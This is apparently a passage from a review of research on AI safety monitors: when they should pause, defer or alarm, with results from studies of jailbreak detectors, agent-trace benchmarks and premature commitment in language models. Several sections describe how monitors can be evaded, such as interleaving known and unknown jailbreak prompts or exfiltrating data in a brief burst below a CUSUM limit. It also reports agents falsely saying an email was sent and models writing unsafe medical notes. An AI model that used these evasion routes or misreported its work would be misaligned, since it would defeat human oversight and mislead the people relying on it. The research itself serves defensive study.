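Besides letting harm continue, deferral can create a backlog, because a pause often means waiting for a person to review the case. A team that can check 100 cases a day but receives 120 falls another 20 behind every day. After ten days, a new case waits two days for its review. If the longer wait raises the loss from a pause in the example from 0.5 to 2, pausing is the best choice only at probabilities between 30% and 70%. At a loss of 4, it is never the best choice. Deferring over a wide range of probabilities can therefore make deferral less useful, because the extra cases slow down every review.

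In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of customer-service agents, overloaded reviewers check the most alarming actions until they reach capacity, and block nine out of ten harmful actions that they check. The first units of review capacity each reduce a measure of extreme losses by about $4,056, and the last by only $589. Even with reviewers working at full capacity, about 6.6 in every 10,000 sessions end in an irreversible catastrophe, or about 660 a year for a service with a million sessions a year. These figures illustrate how a bottleneck works, but Nagaraj and Lee chose the reviewers' capacity and accuracy for the simulation and did not measure them.

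The evidence may also never arrive. A supplier may not answer a query about a work order, or the decisive log may not exist. In the example at 80% confidence, a monitor that pauses without getting the evidence loses 0.5 and still faces the expected loss of 2 from blocking. Pausing is worthwhile only if the evidence arrives more than half the time. At 50% confidence, where the monitor has more to learn, a 12.5% chance is enough. A monitor that defers therefore needs a deadline and a default action to take when it passes.

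Slow decisions can also be less accurate, but this is weaker evidence against waiting than it seems. Suppose a monitor in Che and Mierendorff's model starts out 80% sure of danger and looks for proof of safety. If it finds proof, it decides early and correctly. If a search that would find proof in 85% of safe cases finds none, the chance of danger rises to 96.4%, and a monitor that then blocks is wrong in 3.6% of cases. Among cases that start with the same confidence, only the late decisions can be wrong.

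But waiting did not cause those errors. If the monitor had blocked at the start, it would have been wrong in 20% of cases. The pattern also reverses when the decision-makers in the model start with different levels of uncertainty. Those who start more uncertain generally take longer, and if evidence is easy enough to get, they wait for proof and make no mistakes. So if late decisions in a log turn out worse, that alone is not a reason to decide earlier.

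### Acts that leave no time to react

A pause can only help if the monitor calls it in time. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, argue in their preliminary paper of August 2026 that for some acts no monitor can. They consider an irreversible act that takes no time at all, such as executing a trade. In their model, the rate Λ at which such acts occur depends only on what the agent is able to do. The chance of at least one by time T is

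1 − e^(−ΛT),

regardless of how many monitors there are, how often they look or where their alarm limits lie. If Λ is one in 1,000 per day, the chance over a year is about 31% with or without monitoring. Only taking the ability away from the agent lowers it. Trading firms, for example, limit the size of an order at the gateway to the exchange, because spotting an oversized trade afterwards doesn't undo it.

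The proof assumes that the act has no duration. Nagaraj and Lee examine what happens without this assumption. If some time passes between the start of the act and the point of no return, a monitor can intervene if it can detect the problem and react within that time. Settlement delays, confirmation steps and staged commits are meant to provide this time. In a staged commit, an agent prepares a change and a separate step makes it final. Gates on agents' actions likewise hold a step until a check has passed.

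The delay has to be long enough for the monitor to detect a change. In the earlier example, a CUSUM monitor with a limit of eight needed 18 steps on average. At one step every ten seconds, that is three minutes, so a one-minute settlement delay would rarely be enough. Nagaraj and Lee classify built-in delays as prevention, because they change the act itself, and say that more monitoring can't replace them. But delays also depend on monitoring, since an hour's delay before a payment prevents nothing unless a person or program checks the payment during that hour.

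The proof also makes a stronger assumption, that monitoring can't change the rate Λ. This is plausible for an act that comes without warning. In the database run, however, an agent trying to steal the customer table would probably have needed administrator rights and an outside connection before it could send the data. A monitor that stopped it at either step would have made the transfer less likely, even if the transfer itself took no time. The argument therefore applies only to irreversible acts that are sudden and give no usable warning. The paper's simulation can't test this assumption because it draws the time of the catastrophe at random, independently of anything the monitors do. Its finding that monitoring makes no difference follows from that design.

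### Seeking reward or information

The calculations above minimise average loss, but an organisation may accept a slightly higher average loss in exchange for more predictable results. *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (Barendregt, Gold and colleagues, 2025) compares two strategies in a simulated search for food. In the main runs, a forager had ten time steps. At each step it could either make an observation that was right 75% of the time or commit to one of two food patches. Each commitment brought a reward or a penalty of 100, and a correct choice did not always earn the reward. After each commitment, the better patch could change.

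One strategy maximised average reward, and the other reduced uncertainty about which patch was better. The reward-seeking strategy usually earned more on average, by roughly a quarter to a third of the reward for a correct choice. The information-seeking strategy earned more consistently, as measured by average reward divided by its standard deviation. When the foragers gave no weight to the future, the reward-seeking ones stopped making observations altogether and could then earn less than the information-seeking ones in very changeable or unreliable environments.

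When the patches seldom changed and rewards were reliable, both strategies committed at every step without observing first. The forager learned more about the patches from the result of a commitment than it would have from another observation. But when a monitor shuts down a run, it cuts off the evidence about how the run would have ended, so waiting is more valuable for a monitor than for the forager.

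In the model, patches changed only between decisions, but an AI agent can become unsafe while a monitor is still gathering evidence. Barendregt and colleagues expect changes during a decision to widen the difference between the two strategies, but they did not simulate such changes.

### Two measurements of deferral

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) measures how errors fall when a guard, ResponseGuard, can refer cases onward. ResponseGuard is a small model that reads a user's request, a chatbot's answer and any accompanying image, and estimates the chance that the answer is harmful. It was wrong in 17.2% of all cases. When it referred the half it was least confident about, its error rate on the rest was 5.5%. The error rate fell from 15.3% to 4.1% for text and from 20.1% to 8.4% for images.

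These figures imply that ResponseGuard alone would have been wrong in about 29% of the cases it referred. If each error counts as a loss of 10, relying on its verdicts in those cases would lose 2.9 per case on average. A second check would lose 1.5 under the assumptions of the earlier example, so referral would be better. But Na did not measure what happened to the referred cases, and a second reviewer who was also wrong in 29% of them would add work without reducing errors. Half of all cases is also a very large share for a busy service to send to people, and Na did not derive that share from losses like these.

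Referral also needs scores that distinguish doubtful cases from clear ones. ResponseGuard's confidence differed from its accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average. Another guard, which writes out its reasoning before each verdict, put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so almost no cases fell in between to be referred. SafeDream, a conversation monitor, has an intermediate zone for doubtful cases.

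In a separate test, Na fed answers to ResponseGuard one sentence at a time and cut each answer off the first time its score crossed the threshold. This interrupted 95% of harmful answers before they finished, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. Pausing briefly and checking again might have saved some of the harmless answers, though the test did not include that option.

The other measurement comes from medical research. Before writing a systematic review, researchers sort through the titles and abstracts of many studies to find the relevant ones. If a program wrongly excludes a study, that is a premature clearance, because people may never look at it again. In *A Tale of Two Thresholds*, Nowak, Opalek and colleagues tested a program that includes studies with high scores, excludes those with low scores and defers the rest to a person. They simulated its use on 160 reviews from Cochrane, which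 publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, using 60 to set the thresholds and the other 100 for testing.

With realistic rates of human error, the method found at least 95% of the relevant studies and left only 2% to 3% of records postponed. In one stress test, the researchers trained the program on random labels, so its scores meant nothing. The share of postponed records rose to 12.6%, but the method still found 97.5% of the relevant studies, presumably owing much of that result to the human screener.

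In another stress test, the simulated screener tended to agree with the program. The method then found fewer than 90% of the relevant studies, but the numbers of disagreements and postponed records stayed low, so anyone monitoring only those numbers would have missed the problem. Referring a case to a reviewer who repeats the program's verdict takes time but can't correct the decision.

The results come from a conference abstract by employees of the company Evidence Prime, who simulated both the program's users and the users' mistakes. Nowak and colleagues also deliberately chose a weaker program without a large language model. A stronger one might postpone fewer records, but people might also be quicker to agree with it.

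## Tests of monitors that judge unfinished text and actions

In five studies from 2026, researchers tested monitors on recorded or simulated data for which they already knew the right answers.

### One threshold against a sequential test

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares a simple alarm with a more elaborate one. Both use a verifier, a separate model that reads the text so far and estimates at each step how likely it is to be safe or correct. The simple alarm is a first-crossing rule, which goes off as soon as this estimate falls below a fixed limit.

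Schirmer and colleagues set the limit using complete sequences. They take recorded sequences that ended well and count how many would have triggered an alarm at any step. The target rate therefore applies to complete sequences, not to single steps. With n safe recordings and a target rate of ε, they choose the highest limit that satisfies

(false alarms among the recordings + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 99 safe recordings and a target of 5%, the limit can be set to produce up to four false alarms on those recordings. The false alarm rate on new sequences then stays at or below 5% on average, provided they resemble the recordings. A stricter version keeps the rate below the target with a chosen level of confidence. At 90% confidence, the limit can produce only one false alarm on the same recordings, so it has to be lower and the monitor catches fewer bad sequences.

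The elaborate alarm is the e-valuator, a sequential test that Sadhuka and colleagues introduced in 2025. It learns from recordings how the scores of good and bad sequences tend to develop. At each step, a classifier takes all the scores so far and estimates f, the probability that the sequence will end well. The monitor turns this into a likelihood ratio,

M = (1 − f)/f × q/(1 − q),

where q is the share of recorded sequences that ended well. One version, e-valuator-anytime, raises the alarm when M reaches 1/α, the limit for an anytime-valid test with false alarm rate α. The other, e-valuator-PAC, bases its limit on the highest values that M reached in a separate set of good sequences.

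The formula makes the monitor act on weaker evidence of a wrong answer when the model is usually right. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the mathematics problems in the test, and Mistral-7B solved 26%. With α at 5%, M has to reach 20 for either model. For Claude, this happens when f falls to 31%, so the monitor raises the alarm when the estimated probability of a wrong answer is only 69%. For Mistral, that probability has to reach 98%. In 100 of Claude's solutions, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate would flag four or five correct ones and catch at most ten wrong ones.

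On the mathematics problems, the monitors mostly kept to their target false alarm rates. The exception was e-valuator-anytime, which exceeded targets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions, possibly because its guarantee assumes the true likelihood ratio and the monitor uses only an estimate. At low targets, it also caught more wrong solutions than any other monitor, partly because it raised more false alarms than its targets allowed. E-valuator-PAC caught about as many as the stricter threshold.

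The threshold monitors flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average, much earlier than the e-valuators. They were also faster in two tests on harmful text, one using conversations in which people had tried to make a language model misbehave and the other using single answers that the monitor read word by word. E-valuator-PAC, one of the sequential tests, caught the largest share of the harmful conversations, but the thresholds caught the largest share of the harmful answers.

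The difference in speed can mislead because the average delay covers only the bad sequences that a monitor catches. Suppose one monitor catches 50 errors, all halfway through the sequence. A second catches the same 50 at the same point, plus 30 harder ones 90% of the way through. The second monitor's average delay is 65%, although it is never slower on any error. The delay is also measured from the start of the sequence, not from the first mistake, so an alarm at step two counts as early detection even if the solution only goes wrong at step six.

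The choice of verifier made a larger difference than the choice of rule. On Mistral's solutions, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier's scores with the model's own confidence in each word it wrote, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain. At a false alarm target of about 30%, all four monitors went from catching over 90% of wrong solutions to catching around 50%.

The simple monitor's alarm stays on once triggered, because the monitor outputs "unsafe" at each step if any score so far was below the limit. Schirmer and colleagues suggest that an alarm could stop the text, call a stronger verifier or bring in a person. They leave additional checks after an alarm to future work.

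### Adding up risk in conversations

In a multi-turn jailbreak, an attacker tries to get a language model to produce something it would normally refuse by spreading the request over several messages, none of which looks alarming alone. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built *SafeDream*, a monitor that computes a risk score at each turn from the internal state of the language model, Qwen2.5-7B. A CUSUM adds up how far these scores exceed the normal level for harmless conversations, and SafeDream raises the alarm when the total reaches a limit.

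When the total enters an intermediate zone just below that limit, SafeDream simulates how the conversation might continue. It runs eight three-turn continuations with messages from recorded attacks and eight with messages from harmless conversations. If the total ends much higher after the attack messages than after the harmless ones, SafeDream raises the alarm immediately. Otherwise, the conversation continues and SafeDream scores the next real message.

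This is almost the reverse of a deferral region, because the purpose of the zone is to act before more evidence arrives. The simulation draws its messages at random from other people's conversations, so it can show that the language model would probably give way if this user attacked, but not whether the user is going to attack. A further message from the user could provide evidence of that. At that point, a chemistry student whose questions have made the model more compliant might look the same as an attacker.

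Yan and colleagues measured how many turns before the model's first harmful answer each monitor raised an alarm. On their main benchmark, whose conversations last about five turns, SafeDream raised the alarm 1.11 turns early on average and flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations. WildGuard, which judges each turn separately, raised it half a turn late on average and flagged 22.4%. They then removed parts of SafeDream to see what each contributed.

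| Version of SafeDream | Turns before the harmful answer | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.11 | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| Without CUSUM | 1.49 | 93.8% | 13.8% |
| Without simulated continuations | 0.53 | 75.4% | 10.2% |
| Simulating attacks only | 1.01 | 86.2% | 25.6% |

Adding up the evidence therefore delayed the alarm by about 0.4 turns and missed another 51 of every 1,000 attacks, but it avoided interrupting 59 of every 1,000 harmless conversations. If missing an attack is 50 times as bad as interrupting a harmless conversation, CUSUM is worthwhile as long as fewer than about 2.3% of conversations are attacks. This threshold would be lower if the calculation included the value of an earlier warning.

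The third row is harder to interpret. The simulations can only add alarms, so removing them and changing nothing else could not increase the share of harmless conversations flagged. Yet that share rose from 7.9% to 10.2%. The version without simulations must also have differed in its training or its limits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the intermediate zone.

The test may also understate false alarms. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation on the same topic as each attack. Three classifiers then checked every turn, and any conversation with a flagged turn was regenerated. This removes conversations in which a user says something alarming and explains it later, which are the ones where a monitor is most likely to commit too early.

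### Three crossings in a row

A monitor can also wait for confirmation. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes Persist-3, a detector that does this to recognise when an attacker has switched to a method the defenders have never seen. It compares each incoming prompt with recorded prompts from every known attack method. For each method, it calculates a p-value, roughly the share of recorded prompts at least as unusual as the new one, and averages the evidence against that method over the last ten prompts. It raises the alarm if even the best-fitting method explains the prompts poorly three times in a row.

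The limit on the average corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.09. One such value is weak evidence, so the detector relies on ten together. The three consecutive crossings add less confirmation than three independent averages would, because each average shares nine of its ten prompts with the next. In the bound that Qian and colleagues prove on false alarms, the three windows count as about 11 independent prompts instead of 30.

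They also tested other numbers of crossings, resetting the limit for each using only known attack methods. The delays are averages over the streams in which the new method was detected.

| Consecutive crossings required | Switches to a new method detected | Average delay in prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7% | 7.8 |
| 2 | 42.8% | 8.6 |
| 3 | 46.7% | 8.9 |
| 4 | 52.1% | 10.0 |

The detection rate more than doubled when the detector required four crossings of its limit instead of one, though this delayed detection by about two prompts. Isolated crossings happen by chance even when the attack method is known, so a detector that reacts to a single crossing needs a high limit to avoid false alarms. Requiring several crossings allows a lower limit, which lets the detector pick up weaker evidence.

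A longer memory improved detection further. SR-DKW, a competing detector that accumulates evidence over the entire stream, detected 64.8% of new methods in streams of 1,000 prompts, compared with 45.8% for Persist-3. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that used one known method throughout. In a separate test on short streams, SR-DKW took about three prompts longer on average than Persist-3. When Qian and colleagues lengthened the streams from 40 prompts to 1,000 and kept the limits fixed, SR-DKW's false alarm rate rose from zero to 14.8%, while Persist-3's rose from 0.05% to 1%.

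Persist-3's short memory is an advantage when an attacker switches from one known method to another. Just after the switch, the last ten prompts are a mixture that neither method fully explains, which can cause a false alarm. After 12 prompts from the second method, however, the old prompts can no longer affect the calculation. The researchers confirmed this by running the detector on pairs of streams that differed only before the switch. From the twelfth prompt after the switch onwards, its decisions on both streams were identical in all 330 test configurations.

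But once Persist-3 raises an alarm, the system sends every later prompt in the stream to stricter review, even if the calculation returns to normal. Qian and colleagues found an alarm after the switch in 507 of 10,640 streams that switched between known methods. All 507 first alarms came within 11 prompts of the switch, after which prompts from the first method could no longer affect the calculation.

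These 507 alarms are the closest these studies come to a direct count of premature commitments. The mixture of evidence that caused the confusion would have cleared from the calculation within a few more prompts. Most of the alarms would probably have cleared too if the detector had been able to withdraw them, though the researchers did not count how many. The alarms may not have done much damage, since the prompts in these streams were attacks anyway and stricter review is milder than a ban.

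Qian and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks to see what the detector would add to two existing guards. Persist-3 raised the share of otherwise successful attacks that the system intercepted from 39.7% to 47.1% with one guard, and from 30.4% to 37.4% with the other. For every 100 additional prompts it sent to review, it caught five to seven successful attacks. These figures assume that review always prevents the harmful answer. Because the streams contained only attack prompts, the replay can't show how many ordinary requests a permanent escalation would delay.

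### Signals that fade before the alarm

An attacker can exploit the need for sustained evidence. When Qian and colleagues alternated 12 prompts from an unknown method with 12 from a known one, Persist-3 raised the alarm in 45% of the unknown stretches. With stretches of three prompts, it did so in 8%, because the prompts from the known method kept returning the average to normal. It still raised the alarm at some point in 61% of these streams.

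A signal can also fade because the monitored system corrects itself. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, studied this in classifiers that keep learning while in use. A separate CUSUM-type monitor adds up the classifier's errors to warn operators when the data change. Suppose a change raises the error rate by 33 percentage points and the monitor warns when its total reaches 50. After a small allowance for noise, the total grows by about 0.32 per prediction, so a warning takes about 156 predictions. If the classifier adapts before then, the errors stop and the total falls back towards zero.

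In 1,080 simulated runs modelled on financial data, the monitor detected none of the changes when the classifier was an adaptive random forest, a group of voting decision trees that can replace members that fail. It detected 932 of them when the classifier was a single, simpler tree without that ability. Larger changes could be harder to detect. In another simulation with a limit of 25, the monitor caught 92% of changes that raised the error rate by about 33 points, but only 4% of those that raised it by 50, because the forest adapted so quickly to the largest changes that it produced less total error.

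With the limit lowered to eight, the monitor reliably detected changes of more than 15 points, but it raised too many false alarms when the data contained ordinary noise. The forest could add to the false alarms by replacing trees unnecessarily, because each untrained replacement caused a short burst of errors. On one real data stream with a single gradual change, the monitor raised 86 alarms with the adaptive forest and 7 with the simpler tree.

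Two other solutions worked better in the financial simulations. ADWIN, a monitor that compares recent errors with earlier ones instead of adding them up, caught 1,063 of the 1,080 changes. The original monitor caught 913 when used with a forest that cannot replace its trees. But such a forest stays wrong for longer. In a separate simulation, its accuracy after the most severe change was about 24 percentage points below the adaptive forest's.

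Minato and colleagues did not test monitors of language models. A missed change matters less when the classifier has already recovered, but an AI agent can do permanent harm while giving only a brief signal. Suppose the CUSUM from the earlier example, which counts warning signs, has a limit of eight. An agent that starts from a count of zero, shows seven warning signs in a row while it copies out a customer table, and then returns to orderly work does not trigger it. The count falls during the orderly work, even though the data have already been taken.

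A rule for brief, irreversible acts therefore can't depend only on whether a signal persists. It also needs a way to react to a single decisive step, such as a check before the agent sends data outside the company. Waiting for confirmation suits cases where each observation is weak evidence and the delay does little harm.

### How much a prefix reveals

Even a good stopping rule depends on what the first part of a run shows. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 records of agents at work, averaging 24 steps each. Nobody attacks the agents. In the unsafe records, the agents go wrong by themselves, for instance by submitting a bank transfer without confirming the recipient, or by reporting that an email was sent after the email tool had returned an error.

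In the main test, language models read complete records and judged whether they were safe. In a second test, Wang and colleagues cut off 400 unsafe records right after the first risky action in each and mixed them with 400 prefixes of safe records. They scored the models by macro-F1, which averages a model's performance on the safe and unsafe classes and has a maximum of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score on complete records, 80.34. GPT-5.5 had the best score on prefixes, 64.43, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 64.35.

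These scores are not directly comparable, because three-quarters of the complete records were unsafe but only half of the prefixes were. Wang and colleagues report accuracy and F1 in enough detail to calculate how many safe and unsafe cases each model flagged. The rates calculated from those counts do not depend on the proportion of unsafe cases. The last three models in the table are specialised guards.

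| Model | Unsafe complete records flagged | Safe complete records flagged | Unsafe prefixes flagged | Safe prefixes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 24% | 40% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 40% | 45% | 13% |
| ShieldAgent | 81% | 74% | 58% | 42% |
| AgentDoG-Llama-8B | 92% | 86% | 91% | 79% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The two general models flagged far fewer runs when they saw only the prefix. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed about one in eight unsafe runs when it saw the complete run, and three in five when it saw only the prefix. Its false alarms also fell, so part of the drop in its score comes from flagging fewer runs overall. But it also became worse at telling safe runs from unsafe ones. Its average accuracy across the two classes fell from 82% to 67%, and GPT-5.5's fell from 73% to 66%.

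These drops are larger than the drop of about two percentage points in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. The tasks differ, though. Also, the complete records in HINTBench contain more than two risky steps per unsafe run on average, so a model that misses the first can still catch a later one, while the prefixes include only the first.

Guards with similar overall scores can make opposite errors. AgentDoG-Llama-8B flagged 79% of safe prefixes and would have interrupted most harmless runs. Qwen3Guard-8B flagged only 7 of all 800 prefixes. Wang and colleagues used the guards' standard instructions without adapting them to this task, which may have put the guards at a disadvantage.

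More reasoning did not reliably make up for missing evidence, or even help when the records were complete. On complete records, GPT-5.5 scored 72.95 with a low reasoning setting and 68.77 with a high one. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.12 without extended reasoning and 75.32 with the largest reasoning allowance. Results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were mixed. A monitor may therefore gain little from pausing if it only reasons further about the same evidence.

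Wrongly judging a prefix safe is an ordinary miss if the monitor keeps reading, and flagging a run on weak evidence would often be worse. But the miss is serious when the first risky action can't be undone. In the bank transfer, the prefix ends after the agent has submitted the payment, so even a correct alarm comes too late to stop the submission, although the bank might still be able to cancel the payment if there is a settlement delay.

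The task is probably cleaner in the benchmark than in practice. Three reviewers checked each of 1,147 candidate records, and Wang and colleagues kept only those that all three accepted. The researchers generated most of the records from 30 designed scenarios. Another 60 reconstruct patterns from real office agents, but that is too few to rank the models reliably.

### Correction after an alarm

None of these five studies measures how often later evidence would have corrected an alarm. Schirmer and colleagues measure false alarms, catches and delay, and Yan and colleagues measure how early the alarm comes. Qian and colleagues track their detector's calculation after an alarm but don't report how many alarms it would have withdrawn. Minato and colleagues study missed and late alarms. Wang and colleagues give each model a single prefix per run, and say that their test can't show whether a monitor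 would block harm or recover from a mistake.

The false alarm rate gives only an upper limit on how often a monitor stops safe runs prematurely. Suppose two monitors each wrongly flag 50 of 1,000 safe runs, so the usual tests give both a false alarm rate of 5%. With the first monitor, the scores return to normal within three steps in 40 of those 50 runs, so a short pause would have saved most of them. With the second, the scores return to normal that quickly in only two runs, so a pause would have made almost no difference.

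Researchers with complete recordings could measure the difference by continuing to score each run after its first alarm. They would need to include runs with correct alarms, because scores can also return to normal during a real attack. If scores returned to normal within three steps in 30 of 50 unsafe runs, a monitor that withdrew its alarm whenever this happened would let those 30 attacks continue.

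## Experiments on how early AI agents settle

Few experiments on when AI agents settle show that the agents committed prematurely. Some show only that an agent settled, meaning that its behaviour or answer became stable. Others show that the agent was wrong, but not whether more evidence would have corrected it.

### Agreement between repeated runs

Mehta and Datta looked for settling inside a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, as it answered questions by searching documents. The model worked in steps, each with a thought, an action such as a search, and the result. They ran each of 100 questions ten times, with some randomness in the model's word choice so that runs of the same question could diverge.

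At each step, the researchers recorded the model's hidden state, a list of 8,192 numbers from one of its internal layers that reflects the text it has processed so far. They compared the step 4 lists from different runs of the same question using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction. Each question's score is the average similarity across the 45 possible pairs of its ten runs. A high score means the runs had reached similar internal states by step 4. The score can't show whether any single run had committed to an answer, because it only compares runs with each other.

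Questions with more similar hidden states at step 4 had steadier runs, meaning that the number of steps varied less from run to run. The correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounts for about 12% of the variation in steadiness between questions. Mehta and Datta chose step 4 after checking 55 combinations of step and layer, but the result held after they corrected for that search. They also found the pattern in two other models, and it was stronger on a second set of questions.

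Much of the link between hidden states and steadiness arises because runs that retrieve the same documents tend to have similar hidden states and behave alike. Overlap in the retrieved text predicted steadiness better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta accounted for that overlap, the remaining correlation was indistinguishable from zero. The link also came from the easy questions, where the correlation was −0.57. It was −0.02 on hard questions, so the measure is uninformative where early settling would be most worrying.

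Similarity also could not separate right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.903 on 62 questions that the agent nearly always answered correctly, and 0.932 on 21 questions where the agent kept giving the same wrong answer. That second group may include some correct answers, however, because the scoring rule required an answer to match the reference text. Overall accuracy under that rule was 70%. In a later experiment, a rule that also accepted answers sharing enough words with the reference put accuracy at 92%, and only four of 100 questions were scored as consistently wrong.

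### Telling an agent to commit

In that later experiment, Mehta and Datta tried to make the agent settle. After step 3, they told it to commit to a strategy, follow it through and not change course or start over. For comparison, they gave it either filler text of the same length, which told it to carry on as normal, or no extra text.

| Text added after step 3 | Similarity of hidden states at step 4 | Variation in number of steps | Correct answers |
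|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.922 | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Filler | 0.979 | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.995 | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The instruction reduced variation by 28% compared with the filler and by 15% compared with no extra text, but the 15% reduction was not statistically significant after correction. There was no sign of better accuracy. The filler made the hidden states more alike, while the agent's behaviour became, if anything, less steady. Adding the same text to every run can therefore raise the similarity score without making the agent settle.

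The instruction did little harm either. Without extra text, the agent reliably answered 89 questions correctly, and 88 of them stayed reliably correct with the instruction. All four that it reliably got wrong stayed wrong. But the instruction had few chances to do harm on this task, because most runs were already heading for the right answer and the researchers planted no evidence against the strategy the agent had chosen. Mehta and Datta still advise against using the instruction in general, because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation.

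They acknowledge that they never directly observed an agent rejecting a correction. Their results show that agents settled, but not whether any settled prematurely. Testing that would require introducing contrary evidence after an agent had settled, as some other experiments do.

### Finding the moment of settling

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, followed individual runs instead of comparing them. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, simple arithmetic questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to fill in a five-line template, working out the sums first and ending with a yes-or-no verdict.

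After each token (a word or part of a word), the researchers calculated how probable the model was to continue with each verdict. They combined the two probabilities into one number,

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no).

A positive δ favours yes and a negative one favours no. At a distance of 2 from zero, the model puts about 88% of the combined probability on one answer. Zhang and colleagues define the moment of commitment as the first token at which three conditions hold:

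- the model favours the answer it will eventually give
- δ is at least 2 away from zero
- the favoured answer does not change again before the verdict.

In the main tests, the model reached this point an average of 17 to 31 tokens before its verdict, in responses of about 37 to 54 tokens. With stricter templates, the gap shrank to between 3.5 and 14 tokens.

This definition works only on a finished run, because it depends on the final answer and on what happens between the two points. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a rule that could be applied during a run. The model counted as committed as soon as δ was at least 2 away from zero and the last three readings (or all available readings, if there were fewer) favoured the same answer. On the question about even sums, the model met this rule almost at the first token, and the answer it favoured then matched its final answer in only 52% of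 runs. Its preference typically switched sides several times before the final answer.

The live rule acts the first time a score crosses a threshold, but the score is not a correct probability. If a score of 88% had meant at least an 88% chance that the model would reach that verdict, the rule would have been right at least 88% of the time. At the first token the model had not yet done the sums, so a strong preference for one verdict was very weak evidence of its final verdict. The rule was right in 95% of runs on another task, comparing two sums, where the preference switched less often.

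Rules tuned on recorded runs did much better, matching the eventual answer in 90% to 100% of new runs. They waited until the response was at least 35% to 75% complete, depending on the task. Progress is easy to measure when the response is a five-line template, but a software repair has no fixed length.

In the comparison task, the model was wrong in ten of 64 runs, and in eight of those it had settled on the wrong answer about 19 tokens before writing it. These errors don't establish premature commitment, because the question contained all the evidence from the start and the experiment did not test whether the model ignored its own later working. When the researchers altered the model's internal state to push it towards the other verdict, δ moved slightly but no final answer changed.

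Mehta and Datta also tested whether partial runs could predict steadiness. Given three runs of each question up to step 4, their monitor ranked a steady question above an erratic one 81% of the time. The test left out the middle 60% of questions, which are the hardest to classify. The method also requires running the same task three times, which is harmless for a document search but not for an agent that makes payments.

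### A claim of silent failure

Ruddell (March 2026) claims in *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* that some models settle on wrong answers without any internal sign that would let a monitor intervene. Ruddell, who works at the company SnailSafe.ai, could test three models for such a sign. In Phi-3-mini, a measure of internal activity rose sharply at token 37 and the model settled on its wrong answer at token 94, which would have given a monitor 57 tokens to act. Ruddell reports no warning sign in Mistral-7B-Instruct or Llama-3.2-3B.

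The evidence for this is weak because the wrong answers came from misleading prompts, although Ruddell describes the failure as happening without an attack. In one puzzle, the model starts with 8, doubles it, subtracts 4 and multiplies by the number of steps taken so far. The correct answer is 36. The misleading prompt told the model to count reading the problem as a step and gave it the wrong multiplier. A model that answers 48 has followed its instructions, so there may have been no internal conflict to detect.

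The measurements are also hard to check. Ruddell shares the formula for the warning signal only on request. The results for this puzzle include no figures for Llama. They also include none for Mistral-7B-Instruct under an honest prompt, which would be needed to show that its signal had stayed flat. In a repeat with some randomness in word choice, the warning appeared in only 17 of 50 Phi-3 runs. The corresponding Mistral runs used a different version of the model, without instruction training.

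Ruddell also argues that the warning depends on a model's original training and that light retraining can't add it. But this comparison again uses an instruction-trained Phi-3 and a Mistral model without that training, so it can't separate the effects of design and training. At most, the experiments show that errors induced in one model sometimes leave a trace. Where the one undisclosed measure stayed flat, another could still show a warning. The models also received no later evidence, so their wrong answers don't count as premature commitments.

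### Answers given without enough information

In medicine, premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) applies the term to language models. It defines premature closure as inappropriate commitment under uncertainty, where a model gives an answer, recommendation or clinical guidance when it would have been safer to ask a question, abstain, refer the patient or refuse.

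They tested five models in four settings. In two, they removed the correct option from multiple-choice exam questions and told the models they could abstain. The third used 861 realistic health conversations from the HealthBench benchmark, and the fourth used 191 queries that doctors had written to provoke unsafe answers. The table gives the rate of premature closure with the ordinary prompt, then with a prompt that encouraged caution.

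| Model | Adversarial queries | HealthBench | AfriMed-QA exam questions | MedQA exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74%, 54% | 21%, 16% | 68%, 47% | 64%, 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59%, 51% | 25%, 19% | 82%, 66% | 81%, 65% |
| Grok 3 | 90%, 76% | 24%, 16% | 73%, 34% | 75%, 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77%, 62% | 34%, 28% | 53%, 45% | 55%, 48% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91%, 82% | 45%, 38% | 74%, 48% | 78%, 53% |

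The cautious prompt helped every model in every setting, but each model still failed on more than half of the adversarial queries. Grok 3 improved most on the exam questions, partly because it became too cautious. It also gave fewer correct answers when a correct option was available. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on those questions.

These rates cover several kinds of failure. The exam questions had no correct option, so waiting for more evidence would not have fixed the error of choosing one. Some of the adversarial queries already contained all the evidence the model needed. One described a five-year-old with fever and classic signs of appendicitis, then asked for notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the notes without questioning the plan. They sometimes named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis but did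 not act on it.

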